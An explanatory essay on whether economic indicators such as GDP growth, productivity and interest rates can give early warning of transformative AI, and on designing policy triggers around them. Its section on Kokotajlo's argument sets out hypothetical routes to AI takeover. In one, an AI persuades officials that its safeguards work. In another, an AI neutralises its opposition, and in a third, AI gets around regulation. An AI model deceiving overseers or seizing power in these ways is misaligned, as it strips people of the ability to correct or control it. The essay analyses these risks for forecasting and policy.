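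Paul Christiano's test uses actual economic growth. He predicts a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period, growing about 19 percent a year, before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Christiano predicts a slow takeoff because he expects developers to build very powerful AI some years before they build incredibly powerful AI, and he expects the earlier systems to speed up growth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

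Even a slow takeoff in this sense could seem sudden. The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI substitutes perfectly for people and its output triples every year. The table shows this scenario with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
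| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between years 0 and 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. But two thirds of the increase comes in year 4, and growth in year 1 looks normal. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, total output would rise by only a third in the four years before it first doubled within a single year, so the takeoff would be fast. Bottleneck tasks would slow growth in both cases.

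Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their work and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the tasks. Davidson considered using the time between 5 and 30 percent annual economic growth instead, but AI's abilities might increase very rapidly with little or no immediate effect on GDP.

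Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as 20 percent automation. In a simple version of the model, effective compute grows about threefold a year, so going from 20 percent to full automation takes eight years. Including AI's own contribution to research and the economy shortens this to five years, and allowing for uncertainty in the inputs gives a median of about three. Davidson personally puts a 10 percent chance on it taking less than about four months and a 10 percent chance on it taking more than 20 years.

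His measure concerns how much AI could automate, but he estimated this from AI sales at the time. The AI market was worth between $10 billion and $100 billion, while automating 1 percent of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to GDP, so he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent. If the other AI companies together earn as much as Anthropic, the same reasoning would still put AI below 1 percent in late 2026. That seems too low for systems that complete a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

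### Nordhaus's singularity tests

The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asked in a 2021 paper whether the world was approaching an "economic singularity", a point after which improvements in computing make growth rise rapidly. He looked for changes that should already be visible in economic data if it were. The forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises six of his tests.

| Expected as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
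|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Apart from computers, their prices were falling slowly |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking relative to output |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | About a century away at the current rate |
| Information technology dominates the capital stock | More than a century away at the current rate |

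Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. One participant in the discussion objected that he relied on fairly limited, short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions about technological change. The last two tests also extend current trends in a straight line, although a singularity is by definition a break from such a line. In the tripling example, AI output rises from 1.2 to 3.7 percent of human output in the first year. If it kept gaining 2.5 percentage points a year, it would match human output in another 39 years, but because it triples every year, it takes only three more.

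Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) continues the exercise with 12 indicators. The researchers simulate how each series would have behaved since 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level. They call the evidence for a transformation mild if recent data exceed 80 percent of the simulations, and strong if they exceed 95 percent. In May, they found strong evidence in two indicators, mild evidence in three and none in seven. By July, one more indicator showed mild evidence. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

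If nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the 12 indicators would fall in the mild or strong categories by chance, so six is more than expected. But the two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were already rising long before modern AI, and the method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity, where a transformation would matter most, showed no break.

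### What interest rates reveal

Interest rates could give an earlier warning because they reflect what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that either a boom or a catastrophe caused by AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In a simple version of the standard theory,

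real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. Expected growth of 20 percent would raise it to 21 percent, and a 5 percent yearly risk of extinction would add another five points.

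Chow and colleagues first made the argument when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating it. Low rates are therefore reassuring only if investors understand AI well.

Newer evidence suggests that investors do react to AI, but in the opposite direction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major models. Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

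In the simplest model, yields fall because investors expect slower growth in consumption or see less risk of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi note that yields could also fall if investors expect faster growth, because AI's gains might go mostly to wealthy people who save much of their income, or because higher tax revenue might make government debt safer. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell around releases of AI models that developers kept to themselves but rose around releases of those that anyone could download.

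*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) points back towards higher rates. In its model, people's wealth determines how much AI labour they will control, which pushes one-year rates to between 10 and 16 percent before transformative AI arrives. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If people expected AI to lengthen their lives, for example, they might save more for old age, which would lower rates.

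The Stanford researchers classify the ten-year real interest rate as mild evidence because it is elevated but within its historical range. Government borrowing and central bank policy can also raise it. Since good news about AI might move rates either way, a change of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence, but a rise to 10 percent without high inflation or a debt crisis would be much stronger evidence.

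### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that even a perfect measure of world output would be a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. He is most concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come well before any visible disaster, for instance when a company deploys a system that nobody can later correct.

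Kokotajlo starts from the claim that faster growth would be an effect of AI's abilities and would come after them. He doubts that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, could greatly accelerate the world economy within about twenty years. He calculated a median date of 2037 for transformative AI from a model that David Roodman had fitted to the history of world output. He compared such projections to predicting fossil fuel use by extrapolating the planet's temperature. His starting claim is sound for growth that comes from using AI, but the data-centre boom shows that expectations can raise GDP before the AI exists.

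Loss of control, like economic growth, would follow from AI's abilities after some delay. This premise is more controversial because it assumes that AI or the people using it could take or keep power against everyone else's wishes. Someone who rejects it can still accept that growth is a late sign of capability, but has less reason to worry that the sign comes late.

The last premise is that nothing ensures that the two effects happen at the same time. They may need different abilities, and the delays may differ even if the abilities are the same. Suppose AI able to transform the economy appears in 2030, but companies need six years to build the factories and robots. AI able to take power appears in 2032 and needs one year to do so. Growth would then accelerate in 2036, three years after the point of no return, even though the economically useful AI came first. With a two-year economic delay,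 growth would have given a year's warning. The abilities probably overlap, since planning and persuasion are useful in both business and politics, but this does not make the delays equal.

Kokotajlo lists many ways control could be lost before AI automates much of the economy. Such automation requires AI that is cheaper than workers, but a political faction could afford a single AI adviser that cost $1 million a day to run. An AI might need only to persuade officials that its safeguards work, which is easier than rebuilding the world's industry. Rival governments might keep their best systems secret. Persuasive AI could make public debate so unreliable that people fail to respond to the danger, or someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe. Regulation might keep AI out of most of the economy until it was powerful enough to get around the rules.

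Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years, and by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans. World growth did not pick up strongly until about 1850. In Kokotajlo's view, the question of whose culture and values would dominate the world was largely settled before the growth figures showed anything unusual.

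He also rejects growth as a measure of how abrupt a takeoff is. He would call a takeoff slow if, before the point of no return, there had been smaller failures to learn from, widespread concern about AI, many different systems, several competing developers and a world that was already changing in strange ways. Two scenarios show how this can diverge from Christiano's test:

- Weaker AI systems make large profits and alarm everyone for years, but new technology takes several years to reach the wider economy. Growth then jumps from 3 to 300 percent a year. By Kokotajlo's definition the takeoff is slow, but by Christiano's it is fast.
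- A government takes over a country's computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opposition, but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, although people had almost no time to react.

### Objections to the argument

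Kokotajlo prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one, so he is not persuaded by the argument that every measure is imperfect and GDP can at least be quantified. He accepts that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better measure than world output, because investors can respond before the economy changes.

Critics of the colonial example replied that growth was already unusual in parts of Europe by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.4 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, roughly twice the world's rate. Kokotajlo agreed that the example supported him less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better indicator than world output, since growth should accelerate there first. But an observer would also have had to watch the right country. Spain conquered much of the Americas in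 that period, yet its population grew by only 0.13 percent a year, hardly faster than in the previous five centuries.

Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can seize power, so gradual progress should have visible economic effects before AI can take control. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable acceleration, by his definition growth of at least 9 percent a year, might require AI to automate something like 30 percent of people's tasks, and that by then it may also be able to do the few tasks that matter for taking control. This answers the claim that growth must accelerate first, but not the weaker claim that some economic effect will be visible. AI that does 5 percent of people's tasks would have many visible effects without raising growth to 9 percent.

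Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because developers can release AI products much faster than earlier technologies. Companies might therefore have months or years to use one generation before a much better one arrives. Kokotajlo found this helpful but not convincing. He found more support for his own view in Matthew Barnett's comment that major technologies can slow growth at first, as in the productivity J-curve.

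The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests looking for other measures, such as ones that would have shown computers replacing typists. Employment by occupation would have shown this, but GDP would not. Such narrow figures can reveal changes too small to affect total output, but they are hard to interpret, as the studies of young workers illustrate.

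### The prediction tested, 2020 to 2026

Kokotajlo heard people say in 2020 that transformative AI had to be at least five years away, because otherwise "we would have seen massive economic applications of AI by now". The literal forecast was right, since by 2025 nothing had multiplied world growth. Others told him that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to world growth reaching 8 percent by 2025. World growth did not reach 8 percent by then.

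The absence of early growth is stronger evidence against transformative AI by 2032 if such growth was likely to come first. Suppose the probability of transformative AI by 2032 starts at 50 percent. If early growth had a 90 percent chance in worlds where transformative AI arrives by then, and no chance otherwise, its absence lowers the probability to 9 percent. If the 90 percent were instead 10 percent, as someone persuaded by Kokotajlo might say, the probability would fall only to 47 percent.

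In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by November 2026 a mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This progress left economic traces, as the gradualists expected. Anthropic's revenue grew 86-fold in under two years, and Stanford HAI cites an estimate that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year more to US consumers than they paid for it. But national growth shows no clear break, so someone watching GDP would have had little reason to notice the progress that was visible in revenue.

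The short product cycles that Christiano described get new models to customers quickly, but they don't guarantee that one generation will affect the economy before the next arrives. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about half a year, and a large company may need longer than that to redesign its work around any one of them.

People with very short timelines should expect hardly any warning from economic growth. Suppose world output first doubles within a single year in 2029. For the takeoff to count as slow under Christiano's test, output would have to double between the start of 2025 and the start of 2029. After two years of 3 percent growth, it would need to grow by about 37 percent in each of the remaining two. Without such a surge, transformative AI in 2029 would count as a fast takeoff. People who found the calm economy reassuring in 2020 were right about the next five years,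 but it is still an open question whether they were right about the years after that.

### Economic triggers for policy

A trigger is a rule that commits a government to act once an indicator crosses a threshold. A government might agree, for example, to inspect AI companies or to restrict the training of new models if annual growth passed 10 percent. In the tripling example, growth first exceeds 10 percent in year 3, when AI already produces a third as much as people. If statisticians need three months to publish the figure and the government needs nine more to act, AI output equals human output by the time it acts. This example assumes a slow takeoff and that nobody disputes the data.

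A lower threshold would give earlier warning but cause more false alarms. Fortune (2026) reported in February that official revisions had cut US job gains for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson combined the lower number with strong output and estimated that productivity had grown by 2.7 percent in 2025. The figure is now 2.3 percent. A threshold of 2.5 percent would have set off an alarm that later proved false, without any change in AI. Recoveries from recessions can also cause false alarms. US output grew at an annualised rate of more than 30 percent in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first lockdowns.

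Gulf Times' *Measuring AI's economic impact*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that official data are too poor to distinguish a transformation from a bubble. It compares today's economists to the Victorians, who learned more about the effects of steam power from Dickens than from official figures. Faster and more accurate data would shorten the delay between growth and its measurement, but not the delay between capability and growth.

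The right threshold depends on what the trigger does. Let p be the probability that dangerous AI is close, L the loss from acting too late and C the cost of a false alarm. If acting in time prevents the whole loss, a government should act when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose L is $200 billion. If the trigger only starts inspections, at a cost of $1 billion, the trigger is worth using once p exceeds 0.5 percent. If it halts the training of new models, at a cost of $100 billion in lost or delayed benefits, p has to exceed 33 percent. A false alarm may also make governments and companies less willing to respond to the next warning, which raises C. If being late means permanently losing control of AI, L is far larger, and even an expensive precaution could be justified at a low probability.

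Economic triggers work well for policies that address economic effects. If a law extends unemployment benefits when joblessness rises in occupations exposed to AI, it matters little that the AI appeared two years earlier, because the people who need help have only just lost their jobs. A false alarm would mostly mean paying benefits to people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

Rules triggered by economic growth are poorly suited to preventing a loss of control of AI. Such rules should instead depend on tests of what AI can do and on how much it speeds up research inside AI companies, including systems the companies have not released. Company revenue and market value could supplement these measures, though an investment bubble can raise both. A government could still keep very fast growth as a backup trigger, in case companies hid their results or the tests missed something. Growth of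 10 percent that lasted several quarters outside a recovery would be a good reason to act immediately, but growth of 3 percent should not persuade a government to postpone inspections.
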